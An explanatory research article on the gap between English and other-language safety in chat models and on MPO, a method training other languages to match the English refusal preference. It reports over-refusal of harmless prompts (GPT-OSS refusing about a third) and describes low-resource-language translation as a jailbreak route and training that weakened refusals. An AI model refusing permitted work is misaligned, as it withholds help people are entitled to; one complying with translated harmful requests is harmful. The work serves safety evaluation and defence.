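# Preference Optimization That Uses a Model's English Safety Behavior as the Target for Its Other Languages

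## The safety gap between languages and how preference training works

Developers of chat assistants train their language models to refuse requests for help with serious harm, such as how to make a nerve agent or empty a stranger's bank account. Most of that safety training uses English text, so a model that reliably refuses a request in English may comply with the same request in Swahili or Bengali. One family of remedies uses the model's English behavior as the standard and trains the model to behave similarly in other languages. English is usually the dominant language, meaning the one in which a model is strongest and has had the most safety training. The target languages are those in which the developer wants to make the model safer. Low-resource languages, for which little training text exists, are the hard cases.

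### How large the gap is

Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, measured the gap in eight open models across 60 languages. They started with 200 requests from HarmBench, a standard English collection of harmful requests. Language models often refuse to translate such requests, so the researchers removed the incriminating words, translated the harmless frame, and then filled in the blanks in the new language. Another model judged whether each answer was unsafe.

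Apertus-v1.5-8B, an open Swiss model, gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of the English prompts and 8.4% of the Swahili ones. For the older Apertus-8B the figures were 6.8% and 17.8%. Other models vary a great deal (all values in percent; the last column covers harmless prompts built from the same templates):

| Model | Unsafe, English | Unsafe, average of translations | Unsafe, Bengali | Harmless prompts refused |
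|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.2 | 13.7 | 25.1 | 4.6 |
| Apertus-8B | 6.8 | 10.1 | 9.2 | 10.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 8.0 | 5.3 | 14.0 | 7.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 3.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 31.8 |

Olmo is the textbook case: nearly perfect in English, and wrong on a quarter of the Bengali prompts. Llama-3.3-70B does worse in English than in the average translation, though Bengali is still worse than English. Qwen3.5 has almost no gap and refuses few harmless prompts, so the gap is not inevitable. GPT-OSS also has almost no gap, but it refuses about a third of the harmless prompts. (That last figure is probably too high. Safety experts who checked a sample in their own languages endorsed only 65% of the "harmless" labels.)

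Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model often used in this research, 75 HarmBench prompts in each of six languages. None of its English answers were unsafe, but eight of its Swahili answers (10.7%) were. Across the five languages other than English, 35 of 375 answers were unsafe, a difference from English that is very unlikely to be chance (p = 0.0013). But one machine did the translating and another did the labeling, so some of the eight may be translation errors or misjudgments. Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, tested 47 prompts on commercial chatbots and found that plain translation now seldom works as an attack, although English was still the safest language on every model they tried.

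*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence about what goes wrong inside the models. The researchers averaged a model's internal state over harmful English prompts and subtracted the average over harmless ones, which gives a direction that earlier work links to refusal. They then computed the same difference in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili and measured how much of the English direction it contained. The share was mostly under 10%, and in several cases it was negative. Swahili in a Llama model was the exception, at about 27%. These numbers describe hidden states rather than responses, so a low value does not prove that the model would comply with a harmful request. It does fit the idea that the model understands the words without connecting them to the process that produces a refusal.

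### What counts as a successful attack

The usual measure of safety is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful prompts that a model fails to refuse. But a model that is weak in Swahili often produces something that is neither a refusal nor harmful, such as gibberish or an answer to a different question. Researchers disagree about how to count these responses.

Neuwinger and colleagues count only unsafe compliance as a successful attack, so gibberish lowers their ASR. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) count any response except a meaningful refusal as a successful attack, so gibberish raises theirs. Their paper, *MPO*, introduced the main method for matching English behavior, Multilingual reward gaP Optimization (MPO).

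*TukaBench* (2026), a benchmark of harmful prompts for African languages, sorts every answer into one of three classes: jailbroken, refused or deflected, where "deflected" covers misunderstandings and off-target text. Moving from English to African languages did not consistently raise the jailbroken share, but it sharply raised the deflected share and made refusals rarer. Under the rule that Zhao and colleagues use, all of those deflections would count as successful attacks. Their Swahili figures can therefore improve partly because the model now refuses clearly where it used to give confused or off-target answers. That is a real improvement, but a different one from withholding dangerous instructions. Because papers count deflections differently, their ASR values are not comparable, even for the same model and language.

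### Why safety data are scarce outside English

The obvious way to address a gap in training is to add training data, but there is not much outside English. In *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) reviewed nearly 300 papers published at the main computational linguistics venues between 2020 and 2024. English appeared almost ten times as often as Chinese, the next most common language. In 2024, they counted 118 safety papers on English only and 35 on everything else. It is unclear whether developers make up the difference. Of 24 leading models with a published system report, 20 supported many languages, but only 5 reports described multilingual safety training and testing.

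Usable data, like research attention, is scarce. Most of the world's languages have no large annotated safety datasets, according to *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies. Neuwinger and colleagues explain why these datasets are so hard to make. Native speakers willing to write or grade harmful material are expensive and slow to recruit. Human attack-testing gives the best data but is rarely done in small languages. Machine translation of English examples misses local ones, such as a regional extremist group or a slur that only neighbors would recognize. Language models could write the data in bulk, but they refuse because the content is harmful by design.

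### Preference pairs and implicit rewards

Most of the methods discussed here are forms of preference training, which uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. In standard notation, $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the preferred answer (the winner) and $y_l$ is the rejected one (the loser). In safety training, the prompt is a harmful request, the preferred answer is usually a refusal, and the rejected answer complies with the request.

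A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ gives the probability of the whole answer, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\theta$ stands for the weights that training adjusts. These products are tiny, so researchers work with their logarithms. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. It is never positive, and the closer it is to zero, the more likely the answer is.

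The older recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a separate reward model to score answers. It then trains the chat model to earn high scores without drifting too far from its starting point. Rafailov and colleagues showed in 2023 that the separate reward model is unnecessary. The training problem has a known ideal solution, in which each answer's new probability is its old probability multiplied by an exponential function of its reward (and rescaled so that the total is one). Solving that equation for the reward gives

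$$r(x,y) = \beta\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \log Z(x)\right].$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before this training. The positive number $\beta$ sets how heavily the recipe penalizes drift from that copy. $Z(x)$ is the rescaling factor, which depends only on the prompt. A score computed this way from the model's own probabilities is called an implicit reward. An answer has a high implicit reward if training has made it more likely.

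### Three losses

A loss is the number that training tries to make small. The three below date from 2023 and 2024, and later methods either build on them or compete with them. Two of them use the same quantity, the difference between what training has done to the preferred answer and what it has done to the rejected one:

$$\Delta_\theta = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}.$$

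Multiplied by $\beta$, this is the difference in implicit reward between the two answers. $Z(x)$ has dropped out, because both answers share a prompt.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, uses the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\,\Delta_\theta\right)\right].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over all preference pairs in the training data. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. It comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 model of paired comparisons in which the chance that a judge prefers one option is the logistic function of the difference in reward. Reducing the loss makes the observed preferences more probable by pushing up the gap $\Delta_\theta$. The push is proportional to $\sigma(-\beta\Delta_\theta)$, which is 0.5 when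 $\beta\Delta_\theta$ is 0, about 0.12 when it is 2, and about 0.02 when it is 4. The push therefore weakens as the gap grows, but it never reaches zero. If the refusal is preferred in every pair, a larger gap always gives a lower loss, so the formula sets no limit on the gap.

Identity preference optimization (IPO), which Azar and colleagues published in 2024, is a response to that kind of overfitting:

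$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\Delta_\theta - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^{2}\right].$$

The positive number $\tau$ acts like $\beta$ in DPO, so a larger $\tau$ keeps the model closer to its reference copy. Training is ordinary regression to a constant, which is 5 when $\tau = 0.1$. In that case, training raises a gap of 3 and lowers a gap of 8. The target is the same for every pair in every language, however clear or doubtful the example is.

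Simple preference optimization (SimPO), from Meng and colleagues in 2024, drops the reference model altogether and works with the average log-probability per token:

$$m_\theta = \frac{1}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{1}{|y_l|}\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\, m_\theta - \gamma\right)\right].$$

Here $|y_w|$ and $|y_l|$ are the lengths of the two answers in tokens, $\beta$ is now only a scaling factor, and $\gamma$ is a fixed positive margin by which the preferred answer should win. The logistic loss keeps falling as the gap grows beyond $\gamma$, so the margin is not a target like the constant in IPO. It only shifts the point at which the gradient starts to fade.

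Zhao and colleagues use $m_\theta$ to measure the reward gap, also called the margin. A gap of 0.5 means that a typical token of the refusal is about 1.65 times as probable as a typical token of the harmful answer, since $e^{0.5} \approx 1.65$.

Dividing by length matters a lot for safety data because refusals tend to be short and harmful answers long. Suppose a refusal has 20 tokens with an average log-probability of −1.0, and a harmful answer has 200 tokens with an average of −0.8. The totals are −20 and −160, so the refusal scores much higher when log-probabilities are summed. The harmful answer scores higher per token, however, so the reward gap (refusal minus harmful answer) is −0.2.

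Comparing languages also requires the SimPO version of the gap, because $\Delta_\theta$ measures only what training has changed. When training starts, the model and its reference copy are identical, so every ratio in $\Delta_\theta$ equals one and the gap is zero in every language. SimPO's per-token average can show a difference between languages before any training, and Zhao and colleagues found that this difference tracks safety. MPO combines IPO's squared error with SimPO's per-token average, and replaces IPO's constant with the model's English gap on the same example.

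### Translating the pairs

Preference training works in any language, so a developer with good English preference pairs could run them through a translation service and apply DPO to the result in each target language. This is cheap, needs no native speakers, and teaches the model the distinction it lacks. It is therefore the baseline that any more sophisticated method has to beat.

The usual objection to translating preference data is that it introduces noise. Zhao and colleagues argue that translations into low-resource languages are full of odd phrasing and wrong content, and that preference training is very sensitive to bad data. DPO raises the probability of whatever text is marked as preferred, so a refusal translated into clumsy Swahili can teach the model to write clumsy Swahili. If the translated harmful answer is garbled, the model learns to avoid text it would never have written,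 and may still give the fluent harmful answer. The worst case is a pair in which translation has removed the harm, because the model then learns to reject an innocent answer and refuse a reasonable request. Wrong pairs also tend to be hard to learn, which keeps their $\Delta_\theta$ low, and the logistic function gives the most weight to the pairs with the lowest $\Delta_\theta$.

It is less clear how serious this is in practice. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a Hindi experiment in which 40,000 translated samples that had passed a quality filter did as well as, or better than, 200,000 unfiltered ones. So quality matters, but filtering may be enough to address it, at least in a language as large as Hindi. Neuwinger and colleagues also got good results without any English target. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on data from their own multilingual corpus and then applied DPO, and ASR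 on their multilingual HarmBench prompts fell from 15.9% to 2.0%. However, ordinary fine-tuning on example answers produced that entire drop, and the DPO pairs came from the model's own answers, so the experiment mostly avoids the problem of badly translated answers. The training also made the model worse at math, lowering its score on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, from 84.0 to 68.5.

### The data sets

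Zhao and colleagues took their English pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of preference pairs about safety-related questions, and translated a sample of them with Google Translate. They used three other sets for testing. MultiJail contains 315 harmful English prompts with manual translations into nine languages. AdvBench-X contains translated versions of AdvBench, a widely used list of harmful English instructions. CSRT tests whether a model still recognizes a harmful request when a single prompt mixes several languages, as bilingual speakers do mid-sentence.

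## Measuring how strongly a model prefers safe answers in each language

To train a model toward its own English behavior, a developer needs a number that describes that behavior in any language and that training can adjust. The reward gap is suitable because a developer can compute it on a single example directly from the model's token probabilities, and it changes smoothly as the weights change. Attack success rate is a poor choice because the model has to write whole answers, a judge has to read them, and each yes-or-no verdict gives little information about how to change the weights.

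Write $\ell_\theta(y \mid x) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,/\,|y|$ for the average log-probability per token of an answer. For a preference pair in language $t$, the gap is then

$$\text{RG}^t = \ell_\theta(y_w^t \mid x^t) - \ell_\theta(y_l^t \mid x^t).$$

This is SimPO's per-token margin with a label for the language: the prompt, the refusal and the harmful answer are all in language $t$.

### A worked example

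Suppose a model reads the same harmful request in English and in Swahili, and gives the two possible answers these log-probabilities (all the numbers are invented):

| | Refusal | Harmful answer | Reward gap | Difference of totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | −10 over 20 tokens (−0.50 each) | −208 over 100 tokens (−2.08 each) | 1.58 | 198 |
| Swahili | −60 over 30 tokens (−2.00 each) | −307.5 over 150 tokens (−2.05 each) | 0.05 | 247.5 |

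In English, a typical token of the refusal is almost five times as likely as a typical token of the harmful answer, since $e^{1.58} \approx 4.9$. In Swahili the ratio is 1.05, so the two are almost equally likely. Comparing totals instead makes Swahili look safer, because its total of 247.5 is higher than English's 198.

The totals give the correct odds between one exact refusal and one exact harmful answer. But a model that complies can word a 150-token answer in an enormous number of ways, and it spreads its probability over all of them, so any single wording is very unlikely even if the model is certain to comply. Refusals are short and formulaic, so each wording gets a larger share. Totals therefore favor the refusal in every language, and favor it most where the harmful answer is longest. Dividing by length removes most of this effect.

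### Gaps and attack success rates in six languages

Zhao and colleagues tested whether the gap tracks safety in three chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They drew 100 random items from PKU-SafeRLHF and used Google Translate to translate them into Chinese, Arabic, Korean, Bengali and Swahili. They computed each model's average gap in each language, then gave the model the prompts and recorded how often it failed to refuse. GPT-4o translated each answer into English and labeled it a meaningful refusal, unsafe or irrelevant. In an earlier test of this procedure, its labels agreed well with human ones (a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

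| Model | Measure | English | Chinese | Arabic | Korean | Bengali | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Reward gap | 1.58 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| | ASR (%) | 9 | 22 | 15 | 50 | 55 | 57 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Reward gap | 2.32 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| | ASR (%) | 0 | 9 | 4 | 14 | 24 | 26 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Reward gap | 1.87 | 1.81 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
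| | ASR (%) | 13 | 9 | 20 | 21 | 69 | 98 |

Within each model, the languages with large gaps have low attack success rates. The rank correlation between gap and attack success rate, calculated from the table, is about −0.94 for Llama, −1.0 for Gemma and −0.89 for Qwen, where −1 means that one ordering is the exact reverse of the other. The pattern holds without English, with correlations of −0.9, −1.0 and −0.9.

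Qwen's developers trained it heavily on Chinese as well as English, and Zhao and colleagues treat both as dominant languages. Qwen's gap is nearly as large in Chinese as in English, whereas in Llama and Gemma the Chinese gap is less than a third of the English one. The size of the gap therefore seems to depend on what the model learned rather than on some property of Chinese or of the translations.

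The gap is much less reliable as an absolute measure of safety. Gemma in Chinese and Qwen in Korean both have a gap of 0.69, but their attack success rates are 9% and 21%. Qwen in English has more than twice the gap of Gemma in Arabic, yet it fails to refuse three times as often. Equal changes in the gap also don't have equal effects. In Llama, the gap is only 0.07 lower in Korean than in Chinese, but the attack success rate is more than twice as high. A developer who took the gap of 1.58 from Llama as a target for another model would therefore have little reason to expect Llama's English refusal rate.

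### Why the DPO version fails

DPO's implicit reward offers another way to define the gap, as the quantity $\beta\Delta_\theta$ inside the DPO loss. With a copy of the chat model as the reference, this gap would be zero in every language. Zhao and colleagues instead used each model's base version, meaning the network before its developers trained it to chat or refuse. They set $\beta$ to 1 and kept the same 100 items. The results bear almost no relation to safety:

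| DPO-style gap | English | Chinese | Arabic | Korean | Bengali | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.02 | 25.09 | 27.85 | 22.82 | 32.21 | 29.77 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 214.57 | 63.92 | 88.46 | 45.54 | 80.62 | 96.60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.84 | 12.31 | 19.76 | 9.77 | 5.04 | 23.77 |

Llama has its largest gap in Bengali, where it fails to refuse 55% of the time, and Qwen has its largest in Swahili, where it fails to refuse 98% of the time. Gemma has its largest gap in English, but its second largest is in Swahili, its least safe language. The calculated rank correlations between gap size and attack success rate are about +0.43 for Llama, −0.26 for Gemma and +0.09 for Qwen.

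Zhao and colleagues offer three explanations. The first is that the formula describes the reward a model receives during training, while the model's plain log-probabilities determine what it writes. If the base model almost never refused in Bengali, for example, chat training could make refusals much more likely but still less likely than compliance. The DPO gap would reflect the large increase but not the low final probability.

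Their second explanation is that they had to use the base model as the reference. DPO normally starts from a model that has already learned to imitate example answers, and that model is the proper reference, but developers seldom release it. Comparing against the base model mixes the effect of learning to chat with the effect of learning to refuse. The third explanation is length, since the formula sums log-ratios without dividing by the number of tokens.

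All three are plausible, but the comparison cannot distinguish between them because switching from one gap to the other both removes the reference model and adds division by length. Dividing the DPO log-ratios by length would show which change matters more. The result matters for MPO because reward-gap matching requires the gaps in Bengali and English to be on the same scale. It is not evidence against DPO as a training method, since DPO only compares two answers to the same prompt and does not require a common scale across languages.

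### What the correlation can support

Six languages per model is a small sample. If the gap had nothing to do with safety, an ordering at least as good as Llama's would still occur by chance about once in 120 tries, and one at least as good as Qwen's about once in 60. The results for the three models are also not independent, because the models were tested on the same languages, translations and source items.

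MultiJail gives a partial check because it uses different prompts, translated by native speakers. Larger gaps on the PKU-SafeRLHF items also go with lower failure rates on MultiJail for the untrained models, with rank correlations of about −0.83 for Llama, −0.90 for Gemma and −0.87 for Qwen (calculated from Zhao and colleagues' figures). The one sizable exception is that Llama fails on 52% of the Korean prompts and 38% of the Swahili ones, although its Korean gap is almost six times its Swahili gap.

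A more serious problem is that a simpler measure, the model's score on MT-Bench, predicts safety about as well. MT-Bench tests how well a model follows instructions over several turns of conversation, and Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o grade the answers from 1 to 10. Llama scores 7.31 in English, 5.43 in Arabic, 5.38 in Chinese, 5.22 in Korean, and 3.98 in both Bengali and Swahili. Apart from the tie, its attack success rate on the PKU-SafeRLHF items rises in exactly that order. The rank correlations for the three models are −0.99, −0.89 and −0.94, on average about as strong as those for the reward gap. The gap may therefore reflect how well a model knows a language, and that knowledge may affect refusals in some other way.

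Part of this comes from counting irrelevant answers as successful attacks, so poor command of a language can directly raise a model's attack success rate. Qwen scores just 2.37 on MT-Bench in Swahili, and Zhao and colleagues say that it often produces text unrelated to the prompt in Swahili and Bengali, so much of that 98% may be irrelevant answers. The reward gap doesn't measure this problem because both of the answers it compares are coherent. This may be why Qwen has a slightly larger gap in Swahili than in Bengali, even though attacks succeed far more often in Swahili.

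#### Who wrote the answers

To build their training data, Zhao and colleagues had each model answer the English prompts, used its refusal as the preferred answer, and took the harmful answer from the dataset. They then used Google Translate to translate these into the other languages. The measurement probably uses the same items, since Llama's average English gap is 1.58 in both the training data and the measurement. If so, the comparison unfairly favors English, because a model tends to give high probability to text it generated, and in the other languages it is scoring a machine translation of that text.

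Clumsy translation probably doesn't explain the whole drop from English, because Qwen's Chinese refusals would be translations too, and they have a gap of 1.81. But Google Translate is likely to be better at Chinese than at Swahili, so clumsy wording could still account for some of the decline in the weaker languages. An easy control would be to translate the English answers into Swahili and back, and see how far the English gap falls.

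#### Given answers and written answers

The formula scores two supplied texts, but in use the model writes its own answer, which may resemble neither. In the invented example, the Swahili refusal and the Swahili harmful answer both average about −2 per token, which is low for text that a model would produce on its own, so the small gap between them compares two unlikely answers. The average also weights every token equally, though a model's first few words usually determine whether it will refuse. A model could start by complying and still have a clearly positive gap because the rest of the supplied refusal is so predictable.

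Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, scored fixed answers instead of free-form ones because a judge may not be able to tell a bad answer from a broken one in a language the model barely knows. They gave six models a user's opinion and two possible replies, one agreeing and one refusing or disagreeing, and recorded which reply had the higher log-probability per token. Fluent speakers reviewed the translations. Llama-3.1-8B favored the agreeing reply 24.1% of the time in high-resource languages and 31.5% in low-resource ones, a group that includes Bengali but not Swahili. Qwen2.5-7B favored it 26.3% and 42.5% of the time. In languages almost absent from chat training, such as Khmer and Lao, the rates were 35.2% for Llama and 45.2% for Qwen.

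This independently supports one half of the argument, that the per-token preference for the better answer weakens in languages with less training data. It doesn't show the other half, that the preference determines what the model writes. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their measure captures a static preference and not behavior in conversation. Most of their topics also involve harmless opinions, such as those about diet or technology, but the decline was about as large on the four they class as safety-critical, which include illegal activity and substance use.

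#### Measures that use the prompt alone

Some researchers look for the language gap in a model's hidden states, before it writes anything. In *The Hidden Space of Safety*, Verma and Bharadwaj (2025) gave seven models equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic sentences and measured how much the two groups overlapped in the final layer. They compared models before and after preference training where both versions were available. The overlap differed substantially between high-resource and low-resource languages. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Representation-Space Separability* traces the failure to refuse in low-resource languages to a similar overlap between harmful and harmless prompts. This is consistent with the weak refusal directions that Oppong and colleagues found in African languages.

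These measures need no translated answers and no correction for answer length. However, a model can separate two kinds of text internally without doing anything useful with the distinction, and a toxic sentence is not the same as a harmful request. The measures do include harmless text. The reward gap leaves it out, so a model that refused every request, harmful or not, could have a very large gap in all six languages.

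### Tokenizers and the per-token average

Before a model processes text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary. Most of that vocabulary goes to languages with plenty of text, so a common English word is often a single token, while a word in a low-resource language may be several. Shah and colleagues use an existing term, fertility, for a tokenizer's average number of tokens per word. They found that general-purpose models such as Mistral and Qwen agreed with the user more often in languages with higher fertility.

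Higher fertility can also shrink the reward gap even when the model's preference between two answers hasn't changed. This is an inference from the formula, not a finding of either group of researchers. Suppose the English answers from the worked example are translated into a language where the tokenizer produces three times as many tokens, so the refusal has 60 tokens and the harmful answer has 300. If the model gives each complete answer the same probability as before, the totals are still −10 and −208, but the averages become −0.17 and −0.69, and the gap falls from 1.58 to 0.53. In general, if the tokenizer produces $k$ times as many tokens and the totals stay the same, the gap shrinks by a factor of $k$.

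This is fairly realistic, because once a model has written the first piece of a long word, the remaining pieces are often nearly certain. They add tokens to the count but very little to the total log-probability, which pulls both averages toward zero.

Tokenization cannot explain the largest differences that Zhao and colleagues measured. Llama's English gap is about 32 times its Swahili gap, and even a tokenizer that split Swahili into single letters would not make 32 times as many pieces. Tokenization could well distort smaller differences, such as the one between Arabic and Chinese. The results on agreeing replies also suggest that another factor is involved, because Shah and colleagues record only which reply scores higher. Dividing both averages by three would not change which is higher, yet the models still did worse in low-resource languages. Shah and colleagues also call fertility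 a cause of the failure, but languages with high fertility tend to have little training data, which could produce the same correlation.

The distortion runs in the other direction when a training method uses the English gap as its target. Suppose the refusal keeps its total of −10 in the language with three times as many tokens. To reach a gap of 1.58, the model must lower the harmful answer's total to about −524, compared with −208 in English. Equal gaps per token therefore require a much stronger preference over whole answers in the languages that the tokenizer splits into the most tokens.

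## Training other languages to match the English reward gap

For each harmful prompt, Multilingual Reward gaP Optimization (MPO) measures the original model's reward gap in English, which is how strongly it prefers a refusal, and trains the model to have a similar gap in every target language. Zhao and colleagues reason that the English gap is the model's most reliable safety signal because developers put most of their safety work into English and the English text has no translation errors.

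### Building the pairs

The procedure starts with 100 harmful English prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF. For each prompt, the model's own English refusal is the preferred answer and the dataset's harmful answer is the rejected one. Google Translate then converts the prompt and both answers into Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Arabic, Bengali and Swahili. This gives 700 pairs, 100 in each of seven languages. Zhao and colleagues trained every competing method on the same pairs.

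The model writes its own refusals so that training stays close to how it already behaves. If the refusals came from another model, training would also teach that model's phrasing. This mostly helps in English, because the Swahili refusal is Google's translation of the model's text and might be something the model would never write. Zhao and colleagues don't explain what they did when the model complied instead of refusing. This probably happened, since Llama failed to refuse 9 of the 100 items they used to measure the gap in English, and Qwen failed to refuse 13.

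MPO needs preference pairs in every target language, because its loss contains the probabilities of both answers in that language. Lemofouet and colleagues' August 2026 review is mistaken in describing MPO as a way around this requirement. The requirement is stricter than DPO's, because every pair also needs an English counterpart. A developer with 1,000 pairs written by Swahili speakers could run DPO on them immediately, but would have to translate them into English before using MPO. If some of those prompts concerned a local danger that the model doesn't recognize, such as a poisonous folk remedy, the English reward gap could be small, which would make it a weak target.

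MPO minimizes the difference between two languages' reward gaps, where each gap is the difference in reward between safe and unsafe outputs. The review also describes MPO as minimizing the gap itself, but that would make the model less safe.

### The loss

The main part of the loss is a squared difference, averaged over all the translated pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_1 = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\beta\,\text{RG}^t - \text{RG}^d\right)^2\right].$$

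$\text{RG}^t$ is the reward gap in the target language, computed with the current weights, so it changes throughout training. $\text{RG}^d$ is the gap on the same item in the dominant language, computed with the frozen reference model:

$$\text{RG}^d = \frac{1}{|y_w^d|}\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w^d \mid x^d) - \frac{1}{|y_l^d|}\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l^d \mid x^d).$$

Because the reference model never changes, a developer can compute this number once for each of the 100 items, store it, and use it as the target for all six translations of that item. The more strongly the model prefers to refuse an item in English, the higher the target.

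The role of $\beta$ is easier to see after moving it outside the bracket:

$$\left(\beta\,\text{RG}^t - \text{RG}^d\right)^2 = \beta^2\left(\text{RG}^t - \frac{\text{RG}^d}{\beta}\right)^2.$$

So a larger $\beta$ lowers the target and also increases the weight of any distance from it. Zhao and colleagues tried values of 1, 1.5 and 2 and chose 1 for Llama and 1.5 for Gemma and Qwen. Llama's loss is therefore zero when the two gaps are equal, while the loss for Gemma and Qwen is zero when the target-language gap is two thirds of the English one. Gemma's average English gap is 2.32, for example, so its other languages have an average target of about 1.55.

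Zhao and colleagues use the same $\beta$ for every language in a model and say it is meant to balance and stabilize training. A separate value for each language could also correct for differences in tokenization. In a language that needs three times as many tokens as English, $\beta = 3$ would compensate for the smaller per-token gap.

The second part of the loss is the retention term, which protects the model's English abilities:

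$$\mathcal{L}_2 = \mathbb{E}\left[\left\lVert h^d - h^d_{\text{ref}} \right\rVert^2\right].$$

Here $h^d$ is the model's hidden state (a list of numbers) at the last token of an English prompt, and $h^d_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model's hidden state at the same token. The term grows when training changes how the model represents English prompts, but it does not directly limit changes for Swahili prompts. The full loss is $\mathcal{L}_1 + \mathcal{L}_2$, with no weighting factor.

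The model's English behavior can still change during training because the retention term covers only one position in the prompt, not the text the model writes after it. Llama's English attack success rate on MultiJail fell from 14.60% to 2.22% during MPO training, even though the English reward gap was meant to be the standard for other languages, not to improve.

Training uses each pair twice, with eight pairs per update, so it takes only about 175 updates. The learning rate is small ($6 \times 10^{-7}$ for Llama and Qwen, $4 \times 10^{-7}$ for Gemma).

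### What one update does

The gradient of the loss shows which way an update moves the model and how hard. For a single pair, write $z = \beta\,\text{RG}^t - \text{RG}^d$, so that the loss is $z^2$. By the chain rule its gradient is $2z\,\nabla_\theta z$. Since $\text{RG}^d$ comes from a frozen model, it contributes nothing to $\nabla_\theta z$, which leaves

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_1 = 2\beta\left(\beta\,\text{RG}^t - \text{RG}^d\right)\nabla_\theta \text{RG}^t.$$

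The last factor is the direction in which the weights would have to move to increase the target-language gap the fastest. Moving that way makes the refusal more likely relative to the harmful answer. Training subtracts the gradient, multiplied by a small step size $\eta$, from the weights. For a small step, the resulting change in the gap is approximately

$$\text{change in } \text{RG}^t \approx -2\eta\beta\left(\beta\,\text{RG}^t - \text{RG}^d\right)\left\lVert\nabla_\theta \text{RG}^t\right\rVert^2.$$

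The squared length at the end can't be negative, so the sign of the bracket determines whether the target-language gap rises or falls. If the scaled gap is below the English gap, the bracket is negative and the target-language gap rises.

Llama's average gaps, measured on 100 items, give a sense of scale. Its English gap is 1.58 and its $\beta$ is 1. The push in the table is $2\beta(\text{RG}^d - \beta\,\text{RG}^t)$, which is positive when training raises the gap.

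| Language | Starting gap | Distance below English | Loss | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 1.96 |
| Chinese | 0.36 | 1.22 | 1.49 | 2.44 |
| Korean | 0.29 | 1.29 | 1.66 | 2.58 |
| Swahili | 0.05 | 1.53 | 2.34 | 3.06 |
| Bengali | 0.04 | 1.54 | 2.37 | 3.08 |

Swahili's initial loss is almost two and a half times Arabic's, and its initial push is about one and a half times as strong. The push weakens as the Swahili gap grows, falling to 1.16 at a gap of 1.00 and to zero at 1.58.

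These figures understate the loss, because training squares each item's distance and then averages, while the table squares the average distance. The difference between the two is the variance of the distances. If the Swahili distances had a standard deviation of 1, for example, the loss would start at 3.34 instead of 2.34.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two answers, not on how likely either of them is. Suppose that in Swahili the refusal averages −2.00 per token and the harmful answer −2.05. Training could reach a gap of 1.58 by raising the refusal to −1.00 and lowering the harmful answer to −2.58, or by lowering the refusal to −3.00 and the harmful answer to −4.58. The loss is the same in both cases, but in the second the model has become less likely to write the refusal, and the lost probability has gone to text other than these two answers. DPO and SimPO share this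 weakness. Some methods, such as ORPO, avoid it by adding a term that directly raises the probability of the preferred answer, but MPO has no such term for the target languages.

### Gaps that are already above the target

A squared error penalizes a gap that is too large as much as one that is too small. If the English gap is 1.58 and the gap on the Arabic version of the item is 2.00, the bracket is +0.42 and the push is −0.84. Training then lowers the Arabic gap, making the harmful answer more likely relative to the refusal.

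When the scaled gap exceeds the English one, the MPO update shrinks it. An appendix to the MPO paper says instead that the update preserves the gap or makes it larger, which contradicts the paper's own gradient. Zhao and colleagues correctly explain that training raises the gap when the bracketed term is negative. A positive bracket must therefore lower the gap, because nothing else in the formula changes sign. The loss has its minimum at the target, so training moves the gap toward it from either side. Other passages in the paper describe this correctly, including one that calls the loss a penalty on deviations from the English gap.

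This matters because Zhao and colleagues also tried targets lower than some of the model's existing gaps. When they replaced the English gap with a constant of 0.1, Llama's attack success rate on Arabic MultiJail prompts rose from 16.83% to 63.38%. Llama's average Arabic gap starts at 0.60, so the training was pulling it down. A low target should have done little harm if training only preserved or enlarged large gaps.

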